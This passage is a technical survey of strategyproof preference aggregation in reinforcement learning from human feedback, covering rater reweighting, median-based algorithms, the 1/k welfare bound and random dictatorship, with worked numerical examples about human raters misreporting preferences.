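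### Hearing one rater per round

Asking everyone can be slow and expensive, so in a second version the developer draws one rater per round, with odds proportional to the weights, and uses that rater's report alone. Only that rater's weight changes:

$$w_i^{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,\gamma_i^{t+1} + \beta, \qquad \gamma_i^{t+1} = \gamma_i^t\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\theta_i}\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\theta_i}\Big) e_i\right)$$

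Here $\theta_i$ is the probability of drawing rater $i$, $e_i$ is the squared error, and $\gamma_i$ is a running score that starts at 1. Dividing by $\theta_i$ compensates for unequal sampling by giving rarely drawn raters a larger penalty for each mistake. The constant $\beta$ keeps every weight above a minimum, so no rater drops out permanently.

Suppose the same two raters face $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.2$. In round 1, the developer randomly draws rater 1, who reports 0.8 when the first reply is better. Her error is only 0.04, but her weight still falls to 0.997, while the weight of rater 2, who was not asked, stays at 1. In round 2, the developer draws rater 2, who reports 0.7 when the second reply is better. His error of 0.49 lowers his weight to 0.965, and rater 1's chance of selection rises to 50.8%.

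Raters still get the highest expected weight by reporting honestly as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\theta_i$, and Hao and Duan choose constants that ensure this. The regret again grows only with $\sqrt{T}$, but learning takes longer.

### The simulations

The 2024 simulations used real Reddit posts as prompts but randomly generated both the raters' preferences and the "true" answers. With five raters and 100 rounds, the raters' final weights matched their order of accuracy. With 100 raters, average regret fell towards zero, but it stayed level under equal weights and under the median, a rule known to give raters no reason to misreport in one-off decisions.

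The 2026 simulations used five raters of very different quality. The best rater held over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the developer heard from only one rater at a time, the best rater held nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. The test was easy because only the best rater was clearly better than a coin toss and three of the others were worse than chance, which made picking out a single person unusually valuable.

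In a run with 50 raters, Hedge's average regret did not fall, although Hao and Duan gave Hedge the same step size as their own method. For 500 rounds that step size would be 0.08, at which a rater who is 80% sure gains by exaggerating only to about 81%. That exaggeration seems too small to explain the gap.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The "raters" were radio receivers with different levels of noise. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples, their mechanism had a higher win rate than five alternatives. But this win rate counts only the test questions that the fine-tuned model gets right and the original gets wrong. On the 5,000 test questions, a model that corrected 1,000 wrong answers but got 2,000 previously right ones wrong would still score 20%.

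None of these tests shows whether people become more honest under the mechanism, because no people took part.

### Facts, values and what a rater wants

The mechanism requires a later check of who was right. The 2026 paper relies on checks such as road sensors, which can show whether a street was congested. It acknowledges that such checks are unavailable for ordinary crowdsourcing on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The 2024 paper instead treats customers' preferences as the truth, which works when raters are mistaken about what customers like but not when people disagree about what the model should do.

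Suppose a rater strongly prefers the shorter of two replies and would honestly report 0.9 for it, but she knows that 70% of customers prefer the longer one. Her expected squared error is 0.57 if she reports 0.9 and 0.21 if she reports 0.3. To keep her weight, she has to predict the customers' choice instead of giving her own opinion. Hao and Duan's proof avoids this by assuming that each rater believes her own preference gives the true odds. If she was asked in order to represent a minority, either she doesn't report her view or her weight gradually falls.

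Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, try to avoid the need for a later check. They consider ChatGPT's feature that occasionally shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Their method takes one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then uses expectation-maximization (EM) to estimate how attentive each user is. If attentive users pick the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, someone who picks it 60% of the time counts as half attentive, and someone who picks it 50% of the time counts as choosing at random. The developer then trains only on labels from attentive users.

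In this model, bad labels come from carelessness, not strategy. A careful user with unusual tastes may also pick the stronger model's reply only half the time, and the method would discard her labels as noise. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when typical preferences differ.

The other doubtful assumption is that raters care about weight for its own sake. Hao and Duan motivate their game with raters who want to pull the pooled report towards their own view, but such a rater has a reason to use weight as well as to preserve it. In the last round, the rater has no later weight to protect. If the second round of the table is the last, rater 2 can move the pooled report from 0.49 to 0.63 by reporting 1, which brings it closer to his own 0.7.

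Even a rater who only wants influence may misreport slightly, because his influence depends on his share of the total weight. In round 1, rater 2 would maximise his expected share by reporting about 0.42 instead of 0.40 if he knew that rater 1 would report 0.8. The theorem doesn't rule out this small misreport. A rater who cares about the finished model, as the groups in Sun and colleagues' game do, would also consider how the pooled reports change its behaviour.

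### When the comparisons are anonymous

Reweighting also requires the developer to record which rater made each comparison. Standard preference training doesn't use this information, since it pools all the comparisons and fits one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts the poorer ones badly.

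They also prove that such training follows the Borda count, the voting rule that An and Du describe. Given enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks replies by the share of comparisons they win. A rater can therefore gain by lying about a close rival to his favourite. Suppose three raters each compare every pair of four replies. Two rank them A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. Each reply is in nine comparisons, of which A wins 8 and B wins 7. If the third rater pretends to like A least, A wins only 6 and B ranks first. This lie changes only two of his votes, the ones comparing A with C and A with D.

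Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal that raters disagree, but it doesn't remove their incentive to exaggerate.

### Do people behave this way?

The best evidence of such behaviour comes from recommender systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online, of whom 657 remained after they excluded technical failures, inattentive participants and extreme outliers. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and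 dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing new. The player actually chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour came from what people believed.

Participants in the "likes" group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as those in the "listening time" group. The promise of personal recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of participants said they deliberately steer the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignore songs they like because they fear getting too many similar ones.

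These results count against a common assumption in work on recommenders, that a user's reaction to an item depends on the item and not on the algorithm that chose it. But pressing "like" more often when likes matter isn't necessarily a lie, and Cen and colleagues describe this kind of behaviour as helping the algorithm learn what a person wants. They also found no significant interaction between the two treatments. If people responded to the information only to improve their own recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly. Cen and colleagues suggest that people may steer out of habit even when they have nothing to gain, which would make the difference harder to detect.

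The evidence from paid rating work is thinner. Hao and Duan cite studies in which many Mechanical Turk workers lied in screening questions, such as about owning a certain device, to get into better-paid tasks. Those workers were lying about themselves for money rather than misstating their opinions to influence a result. Hao and Duan also mention the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate the chance of rain, and attribute it to a wish for influence. Forecasters might equally do this because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine.

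None of these studies measures whether people who rate language-model replies misreport to steer the model, so the size of the problem in RLHF is unknown. A listener who withholds a "like" changes her own playlist, whereas a rater who mislabels a few comparisons among many thousands has very little effect on a shared model and may never use that model. Organised groups of raters, or a firm that supplies a large share of the labels, would have more to gain from misreporting.

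## What strategyproofness without money costs, and the median rule of 2025

If a developer cannot charge raters or check their answers against a later outcome, it can discourage lies only through how it combines the answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that with $k$ raters, a strategyproof method may achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. They also propose a median-based method that avoids this loss, but only if the model can adjust each feature of its replies independently.

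### Raters who care about the finished model

In their model, each reply $y$ has $d$ measurable features, such as how detailed or how warm it is. The developer knows the features $\phi(y)$, and rater $i$'s reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_i(y) = \langle \theta_i, \phi(y) \rangle = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_{i,j}\,\phi_j(y)$$

Only the rater knows the weights $\theta_i$, some of which may be negative. The developer gives each rater $n$ pairs of replies, fixed in advance. An honest rater picks the better reply in each pair with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who lies chooses false weights and labels the pairs as someone with those weights would.

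Hao and Duan's raters want to influence the pooled reports. Here, each rater wants the finished model to earn a high expected reward under her true weights. The developer wants to maximize the average reward across raters and applies no KL penalty.

Suppose there are two raters and the features are detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). The model can give reply a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or reply b, with features (3/4, 0).

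| Reply | Rater 1's true reward | Rater 2's true reward | True total | Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developer trains the model to give reply a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the developer chooses b. Her reward rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while total welfare falls from 1 to 0.75. The lie is hard to spot in the data because she would honestly choose b over a 56% of the time, and she only has to raise that to 68% to match her false weights.

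Maximising the reward of the worst-off rater, as MaxMin-RLHF does, doesn't prevent this. Suppose rater 2's weights are (1/2, 1/2) instead. Reply a gives both raters 0.50 and reply b gives them 0.75 and 0.375 respectively, so the developer chooses a. If rater 1 again reports (1, −1), she appears to get nothing from a, and the developer switches to b to protect her.

In both examples, the liar gains at least half of what the other rater loses. But one liar can destroy almost all welfare for a tiny gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an earlier method that maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' total reward. Suppose four raters each put a weight of 0.25 on the first of three features, and a fifth puts a weight of 1 on the second. No rater puts any weight on the third. Reply a has features (0.99, 0, 0) and gives a total reward of 0.99. Reply b has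 features (0, 0.1, 0.995) and gives a total reward of 0.1, all of it to the fifth rater.

If the fifth rater claims to care only about the third feature, b appears to be worth 0.995 and wins. Total welfare drops from 0.99 to 0.1. The lie works because b has a lot of a feature that no honest rater has a reason to support or oppose. If b had less of the second feature, the fifth rater would still gain by lying, and total welfare would be closer to zero.

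### The 1/k bound

The proof that strategyproofness leads to worse outcomes turns elections into fine-tuning problems. For any election with $k$ voters and several candidates, each voter becomes a rater, and each candidate becomes a reply with a feature that no other reply has. A rater's weight on a feature is then her reward for that reply. This reward is 1 for her favourite, slightly below 1 for her second choice, and close to 0 for the rest, decreasing in the order she ranks them.

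A fine-tuning method that picks one reply for these raters also picks one candidate, so it can be used as a voting rule. If no rater can gain by lying to the fine-tuning method, no voter can gain by lying under the voting rule. In that case, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that either one fixed voter always gets her favourite or at most two candidates can ever win.

Both can choose a reply worth far less in total than the best one. Suppose there are ten raters and the method always chooses the first rater's favorite. She likes X best and Y almost as much, while the other nine like Y best and X least. The method chooses X, which is worth about 1 in total, although Y is worth almost 10. A method that can only choose between two replies does even worse when every rater likes a third reply best and values those two at almost nothing. In the worst case, welfare is therefore at most $1/k$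 of the optimum, however much data the method has.

Randomization does not seem to solve the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice is worth 9.9 in total and any favourite only slightly more than 1, so a random dictatorship again gets about a tenth of the optimum. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to all randomized methods, citing Gibbard's later theorem that a strategyproof randomized voting rule must be a lottery over rules in which one voter decides and rules limited to two candidates.

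This part of the proof is less secure. Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for every strength of preference that fits a voter's ranking, but the construction guarantees this only for the rewards chosen above. A fine-tuning method can also respond to how strongly raters feel, which a voting rule cannot. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), explicitly describing all strategyproof rules for such preferences is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a finite list of options.

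### The median algorithm

Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3. The third rater wants less warmth, so he exaggerates and reports −1:

| Third rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −0.10 | 0.2 |

Under the mean, the lie turns a positive weight negative, and the model becomes colder. The median stays at 0.2 because, as in the reply-length example, a rater below the median can only raise it.

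The developer does not see the weights directly and must estimate them from a limited number of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore combine the median with caution about estimation errors. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes each rater's labelled pairs and works as follows:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. This is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) in the algorithm's name.
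2. Draw a region around each estimate that contains the weights behind the rater's labels with high probability. The region is narrow for features that her pairs tested often and wide for those they rarely tested.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median separately for each feature. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score every model by its expected reward under the possible median that is worst for it.
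5. Return the model with the highest score.

With the weights 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3 and a margin of error of 0.1, the possible medians run from 0.1 to 0.3. They are all positive, so the algorithm makes the model as warm as it can. If the margin is 0.25, the possible medians run from −0.05 to 0.45. Any change in warmth could be a mistake, so the algorithm keeps warmth at zero, the neutral level.

The algorithm is only approximately strategyproof because its caution gives raters a new reason to lie. With the wider margin, the first rater could report 0.4 instead of 0.2. All the possible medians would then be positive, so the model would become as warm as possible, and she would gain 0.2 if maximum warmth is 1.

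### What the algorithm guarantees

The first guarantee limits how much a rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{gain}_i \le c\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \kappa_i = \max_\pi \sqrt{z_\pi^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi}$$

Here $c$ does not depend on the number of comparisons, $z_\pi$ is the list of average feature values of model $\pi$'s replies, and $\Sigma_i$ records how much the features differed within rater $i$'s pairs. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the limit. The factor $\kappa_i$ is small if the rater's pairs tested every feature well and large if they tested some feature poorly. Suppose each pair differs by 1 in either detail or warmth, and a model can raise both features to 1. If half of the pairs differ in detail and half in warmth, $\kappa_i$ is 2. If only 1% differ in warmth, it is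 about 10. The rater cannot manipulate $\kappa_i$, because it depends only on which pairs she received.

This guarantee requires the data to cover every model that the method could produce, while most guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons require them to cover only the best model. The requirement is broader because a rater who considers lying compares the outcome of honesty with the outcome of lying, and both depend on what the other raters report, which could be anything. If honesty only has to be best when the others are honest too, it is enough for the data to cover the model that honest reports produce.

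The limit on the gain can be very loose. With 15 features and pairs that test each of them equally often, $\kappa_i$ is 15. If we set $c$ to 1 and ignore the logarithm, the limit is 1.8 after 1,000 comparisons per rater, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 337,500 comparisons per rater. The actual $c$ includes a factor of about 5 if the largest possible reward is 1, and about 150 if the largest reward is 5. When two replies' rewards are that far apart, raters choose the better reply almost every time, so their choices reveal little about how much better they think it is.

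The second guarantee says how far the average reward can fall short of the best possible one when raters are honest:

$$\text{shortfall} \le c_1 \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} + c_2\,k \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}\;\max_i \sqrt{z_{\pi^*}^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} z_{\pi^*}}$$

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and the second is the loss from estimating weights from limited data. Only the best model $\pi^*$ appears in the second term, so for this guarantee the data need to cover only that model. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. Ignoring the logarithm, if the number of raters doubles, each must label four times as many pairs to keep the second term constant, so the total number of labels rises eightfold.

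The first term relies on a lemma that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean. The lemma is stated for any distribution without extreme tails, but it is false for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. However many raters there are, the median stays near 0.1 and the mean near −0.34. The algorithm therefore makes the model as warm as possible, which gives an average reward of −0.34. Making it as cold as possible would have given +0.34. The guarantee holds if opinions are spread symmetrically around the mean, but raters often split into a majority with a mild preference and a minority with a strong opposing one.

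Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the same limit on the shortfall for raters who follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. They argue that such raters might exaggerate a weight but would never reverse its sign, and that exaggeration only protects the sign from estimation errors. In the example with the wider margin, the first rater's exaggeration raises total welfare from 0 to 0.4. But if the third rater's true weight were −1, the same exaggeration would lower total welfare from 0 to −0.3.

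Both guarantees extend to raters who compare whole sequences of actions instead of single replies. The paper is entirely theoretical, with no experiments on language models or human raters.

### How the algorithm escapes the 1/k bound

The median algorithm needs what Kleine Buening and colleagues call the hyperrectangle assumption. If we plot the average feature values of every possible model, the points must fill a box. If the two features are detail and warmth, for example, every available level of detail must be possible with every available level of warmth.

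In a box, the best model for a given set of weights raises every feature with a positive weight to its maximum and lowers every feature with a negative weight to its minimum, so only the signs of the weights matter. With accurate estimates and an odd number of raters, the median weight on a feature is positive when most raters want more of it, so the algorithm amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and since the features don't constrain one another, a rater has no reason to give up a vote on one feature to win another.

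The elections in the proof of the $1/k$ bound have no such structure. Each reply has its own feature, so giving one reply more often means giving the others less often. When features compete in this way, a rater can manipulate the median too. Suppose the model must choose between a detailed reply with features (1, 0) and a warm one with features (0, 1):

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
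|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The median rule selects the warm reply, although rater 1 prefers the detailed one. If she claims a weight of 1 on detail, the median for detail rises to 0.9 and the rule selects the detailed reply. Total welfare then falls from 1.7 to 1.6.

A result by Wojtowicz and colleagues helps us judge how demanding the assumption is. They consider models that choose between two replies to each prompt. For each prompt, the model can move along the line segment between the features of the two replies, and adding up these segments gives a shape called a zonotope. The zonotope is a box aligned with the feature axes only if the two replies to every prompt differ in a single feature. If one reply is both longer and warmer than the other, the shape is slanted.

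A language model can choose among far more than two replies, which makes the assumption less far-fetched. It can usually write a reply that is short or long and cold or warm, in any combination. But the box requires every combination of extremes for all the features that vary on a prompt. Ten such features have 1,024 combinations, and some extremes conflict, such as extreme brevity and full detail.

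Features that matter for safety can also conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the "alignment tax", the worry that making a model more helpful, harmless and honest can make it worse at other things. For example, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, its scores fell on benchmarks such as SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension.

A developer could look for features that do vary independently, but the rewards must also be weighted sums of those features. If a rater likes long replies only when they are detailed, their reward doesn't have this form unless the developer adds a feature for the combination of length and detail, and that feature would not be independent of the other two. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the features are fixed. They point out that guarantees of this kind hold only approximately if training changes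 the model's internal representation, from which the features come.

The usual KL penalty causes a further problem because it makes the size of the median matter as well as its sign. Suppose a friendly greeting counts as +1 and its absence as −1, the reference model includes a greeting half the time, and $\lambda = 1$. If three raters have weights 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, the median is 0.2 and the model includes a greeting 60% of the time. If the first rater reports 0.5 instead, the median rises to 0.5 and the share to 73%. She likes greetings and her utility doesn't include the penalty, so she gains by exaggerating, even with perfect data and independent features.

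### Medians in one and several dimensions

Economists studied medians as a defence against lying long before anyone applied them to language models. In the 1940s, Duncan Black analysed single-peaked preferences, which have one favourite point on a line, such as a favourite reply length. In 1980, Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules for such preferences that ask only for people's favourite points, treat everyone alike and never pick a point when another would suit someone better and nobody worse. Each of these rules picks the median of people's reports, to which the designer may first add some fixed "phantom" reports.

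Suppose three raters want replies of 100, 200 and 400 words, and the provider adds two phantom reports at its default of 150. The median of the five numbers is 150, but it would be 200 without the phantoms. Phantoms can keep a model near its default, as a KL penalty does, without giving raters a reason to exaggerate.

Moulin's result also explains the greeting example. A rater who ignores the KL penalty always wants more greetings, so she isn't asking for her favourite outcome when she reports her true weight. If she subtracted the penalty from her own utility, her favourite frequency would be 60%. She would then ask for exactly that by reporting honestly, and would have no reason to lie.

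With several features, the developer can take the median of each one separately. This coordinate-wise median is strategyproof if each rater has a favourite level of every feature that does not depend on the levels of the other features. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) traces this line of work from Kim Border and James Jordan in 1983 to the 1990s. Researchers found that, for broad classes of such preferences, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes must split into separate one-dimensional rules.

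Jia considers a simpler kind of preference, common in research on where to place a public facility such as a library. Everyone has a favourite point and cares only about the straight-line distance from it to the chosen point. The point with the smallest total distance to everyone's favourites would be best for the group, but *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) notes that choosing it is not strategyproof, even in two dimensions.

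The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, but it doesn't always minimize the total Euclidean distance to the points people want. Suppose four people want the points (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Each coordinate has the values 0, 0, 1 and 2, so a rule that takes the lower of the two middle values chooses (0, 0, 0). The total distance is 7.7, compared with 5.2 for (1, 1, 1). An older result showed that the median's total distance is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the smallest possible total in $d$ dimensions, which is almost 4 times for 15 features. In 2025, Gravin and Jia proved that the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt{6\sqrt{3} - 8}$, or about 1.55, in any number of dimensions.

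In September 2026, Jia proved that for any group of three or more people, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a lower worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median. The proof first shows that any better rule could be turned into one that always picks the same rank in each coordinate, such as the third-lowest report, and then that no choice of ranks beats the middle one. A rule that treats people differently can sometimes do better. With four people and at least three dimensions, counting one person's report twice lowers the worst-case ratio from at least 1.49 to 1.41. In any fixed number of dimensions, this advantage disappears as the group grows.

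The rule can also rotate the axes at random before taking the medians, and it remains strategyproof because no report affects the rotation. In two dimensions, this lowers the worst-case ratio for total distance to $4/\pi$, or about 1.27. *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (Song, 2026) calculates the exact ratio for measures that give extra weight to people far from the chosen point. For one of these measures, the ratio is 1.35, compared with 1.41 for fixed axes. Rotation makes sense on a map, where both axes measure distance, but it is harder to justify when one axis is word count and the other is warmth.

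The limit of 1.55 depends on people caring only about distance. Moving the chosen point by one unit then increases anyone's distance from it by at most one unit, so a minority can't have much more at stake than the majority. The limit doesn't apply to the raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, because raters with linear rewards can care ten times as much as others about the same feature, as in the example with weights of 0.1 and −1. The median ignores how strongly these raters feel, which makes it strategyproof but also allows it to choose the worst possible model.

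## Voting query by query and random dictatorship over model behaviour, 2026

The median algorithm in effect holds a vote on each feature, which can fail when the features constrain one another. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proposed voting on queries instead. They treat a model as a rule for choosing between two replies to each query. The choice on one query does not limit the choice on any other, so nobody has to trade one vote against another. They prove that a large family of such voting rules is strategyproof, and that a single model can have the same effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery over people. But like the median, these rules ignore how strongly people feel.

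### The impact vector

Each query $z$ comes with two replies. The vector $\alpha_z$ lists how much more of each feature the first reply has than the second. Person $n$ has a list of weights $\theta_n$, one per feature, so $\theta_n \cdot \alpha_z$ is how much she gains from getting the first reply instead of the second. If the model gives the first reply with probability $p_z$, its impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\,\alpha_z\big]$$

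where the average runs over the queries that the deployed model will receive. The impact records how much more of each feature people get than they would from a model that tossed a coin between the two replies. Person $n$'s welfare, again compared with the coin toss, is

$$U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi$$

Welfare is therefore linear in the impact. If one model's impact is halfway between those of two others, everyone's welfare under it is also halfway between their welfare under the other two. Welfare is not linear in the model's parameters. Raising the model's weight on warmth from 0 to 1 raises the chance of a reply that is one unit warmer from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 15 points.

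Suppose there are two equally likely queries. On one, the model chooses between a detailed and a brief reply, which differ by (1, 0). On the other, it chooses between a warm and a neutral reply, which differ by (0, 1). Three people have these weights:

| Person | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 1 | 2 |

Each query comes up half the time, and $p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}$ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so each entry of the impact lies between −1/4 and 1/4. The feasible impacts form a square. With other queries they form a zonotope, a convex shape symmetric around the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside this shape comes from exactly one setting of the model's parameters, ignoring parameters that affect none of the queries. Impacts on the edge require a probability of 0 or 1 on some queries, so a model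 can only approach them as its parameters grow.

Both sums in the table are positive, so the best model for the group always gives the detailed reply and always gives the warm one. Its impact is the corner (1/4, 1/4), and total welfare is 1/4 + 2/4 = 0.75.

A provider that maximises reported welfare reaches this corner only if people report honestly. Person 2's welfare there is 0.25. If she reports a weight of −3 on detail instead of −1, the reported sum for detail becomes −1 and the model switches to brief replies. Her true welfare rises to 0.75, and the true total falls to 0.25.

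### Menus

A general test for strategyproofness, which goes back to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg in 1990, explains what went wrong. With everyone else's reports fixed, a person's menu is the set of impacts that her possible reports lead to. A rule is strategyproof if and only if each person's menu depends only on the others' reports and an honest report always gets her the best item on it. In Vickrey's auction, for example, a bidder's menu is to buy the painting at the price set by the other bids or to go without it.

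When the provider maximises reported welfare, person 2's menu contains all four corners of the square, because she can reach any of them by exaggerating enough. If she reports honestly, she gets the corner worth 0.25 to her, although she could get one worth 0.75 by exaggerating.

A majority vote on each query gives Person 2 the same menu, because Persons 1 and 3 disagree about both queries and her vote decides both. But an honest vote now picks the item she likes best, which is brief and warm. Person 1 has a smaller menu. The other two both want brief replies, so her vote only decides whether the replies are warm or neutral, and an honest vote gets her the one she prefers.

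The test also works for rules that use chance. Because welfare is linear, a person cares only about a lottery's average impact, so a single point can represent each lottery on her menu.

### One vote per query

Wojtowicz and colleagues call a rule "voting by issues" if it decides each query separately, based only on which reply each person prefers. An extra vote for a reply must never make that reply less likely, and a reply that everyone prefers must be chosen. For example, a provider could use simple majorities for most queries but require a two-thirds majority to depart from a cautious default on medical ones.

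All these rules are strategyproof. A person's welfare is a sum with one term per query, and her vote on a query affects only that query's term. Voting honestly can only raise the chance of the reply she prefers, so it is best for every term and therefore for the sum.

| Rule, with honest reports | Detailed reply | Warm reply | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
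| Highest total welfare | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote on each query | 0% | 100% | −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Random dictatorship | 33% | 67% | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The majority vote reaches a third of the best total. It selects brief replies because two people mildly prefer them, although person 1 wants detail more than the other two together want brevity.

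### Random dictatorship

A random dictatorship draws one person by lottery, with odds fixed in advance, and answers every query as that person would like. Drawing a new person for each query instead would not change anyone's expected welfare. Each reply would then get a probability equal to its share of the vote, so a random dictatorship is also a form of voting by issues. With equal odds, it reaches only a ninth of the best total welfare in the example. Like the majority vote, it ignores how strongly people prefer a reply, and it also gives each losing reply a third of the probability.

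Gibbard's 1977 work implies that, in ordinary elections, equal-odds random dictatorship is the only lottery rule that treats voters alike, always picks a unanimous favourite, and is strategyproof for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking (Lederer 2025, *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*). The result applies when voters can have any preferences over whole outcomes. Linear preferences over impacts are a narrower class, so voting by issues can include other rules.

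Lederer relaxes the result by restricting utilities in another way. One of his rules picks an alternative if all but one of the voters rank it first, and otherwise uses a random dictatorship. Suppose eight of ten voters want X, one wants Y and one wants Z. If the Z voter pretends to want X, X wins for certain. He gives up a 10% chance of Z to remove a 10% chance of Y. He benefits from lying if he prefers X to Y by more than he prefers Z to X. The rule is therefore strategyproof only for voters who like their favourite much better than everything else.

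Lotteries have another drawback for a deployed model. If only one of 1,000 people wants the model to give a dangerous reply to a query, a majority vote never produces that reply, but a random dictatorship with equal odds produces it on average once in every 1,000 times the query comes up.

### Turning the lottery into one model

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can implement a random dictatorship, without fine-tuning a model for each person and picking one by lottery. The lottery's average impact lies in the feasible set, and each impact inside that set corresponds to some parameter setting. In the example, the setting is about −0.69 for detail and 0.69 for warmth. This model gives the detailed reply a third of the time and the warm reply two thirds of the time, as the lottery would.

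When there are more queries than features, the single model may answer individual queries differently from the lottery. Suppose warmth is the only feature and there are two equally likely queries, each with two possible replies. The replies differ by 1 unit of warmth on the first query and by 2 units on the second. Two people in three want warmth, so the lottery gives the warmer reply 67% of the time on both queries. The single model gives it 60% of the time on the first and 70% on the second. Average warmth and everyone's welfare are the same under both.

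If everyone agrees on a query, the lottery's impact may lie on the edge of the feasible set. A single model can then come as close to it as the provider likes without matching it exactly.

### What ignoring intensity costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, for any fixed odds, there are preferences for which a random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total. In the bad cases, a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. Suppose there is only one query, one person would gain 10 from the first reply, and two people would each gain 1 from the second. Always giving the first reply produces a total 4 higher than with a coin toss. A random dictatorship with equal odds gives the first reply only a third of the time, so its expected total is about 1.3 lower than with a coin toss.

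They also prove an upper limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss} \le \text{diameter of the feasible set} \times \sum_n \lambda_n\,\|\theta_n - \bar\theta\|$$

Here $\lambda_n$ is person $n$'s chance of being drawn as dictator, $\bar\theta$ is the average of everyone's weights, and the loss is measured per person. The proof works because each dictator's favourite impact is at least as good for her as the impact that is best for the group, so her choice can be worse for the group only to the extent that her weights differ from the average.

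The limit is of little use when people disagree strongly. In the three-person example it is 1.58, while the actual loss is 0.22 and the best possible welfare is only 0.25 per person. The limit also counts harmless differences. If everyone has the same tastes in different strengths, it is positive even though any dictator would choose the best impact for the group.

To see how large the loss might be in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights from four sets of human choices. In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should get a transplant, and in the food data, they chose which recipient should get a donation. Moral Machine is an online experiment about which people a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Community Alignment contains comparisons of language-model replies, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used those made by 2,387 annotators.

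| Dataset | Features | Average split of votes | Share of the best total lost by random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 83 to 17 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 80 to 20 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution | 7 | 76 to 24 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 70 to 30 | 41.8% |

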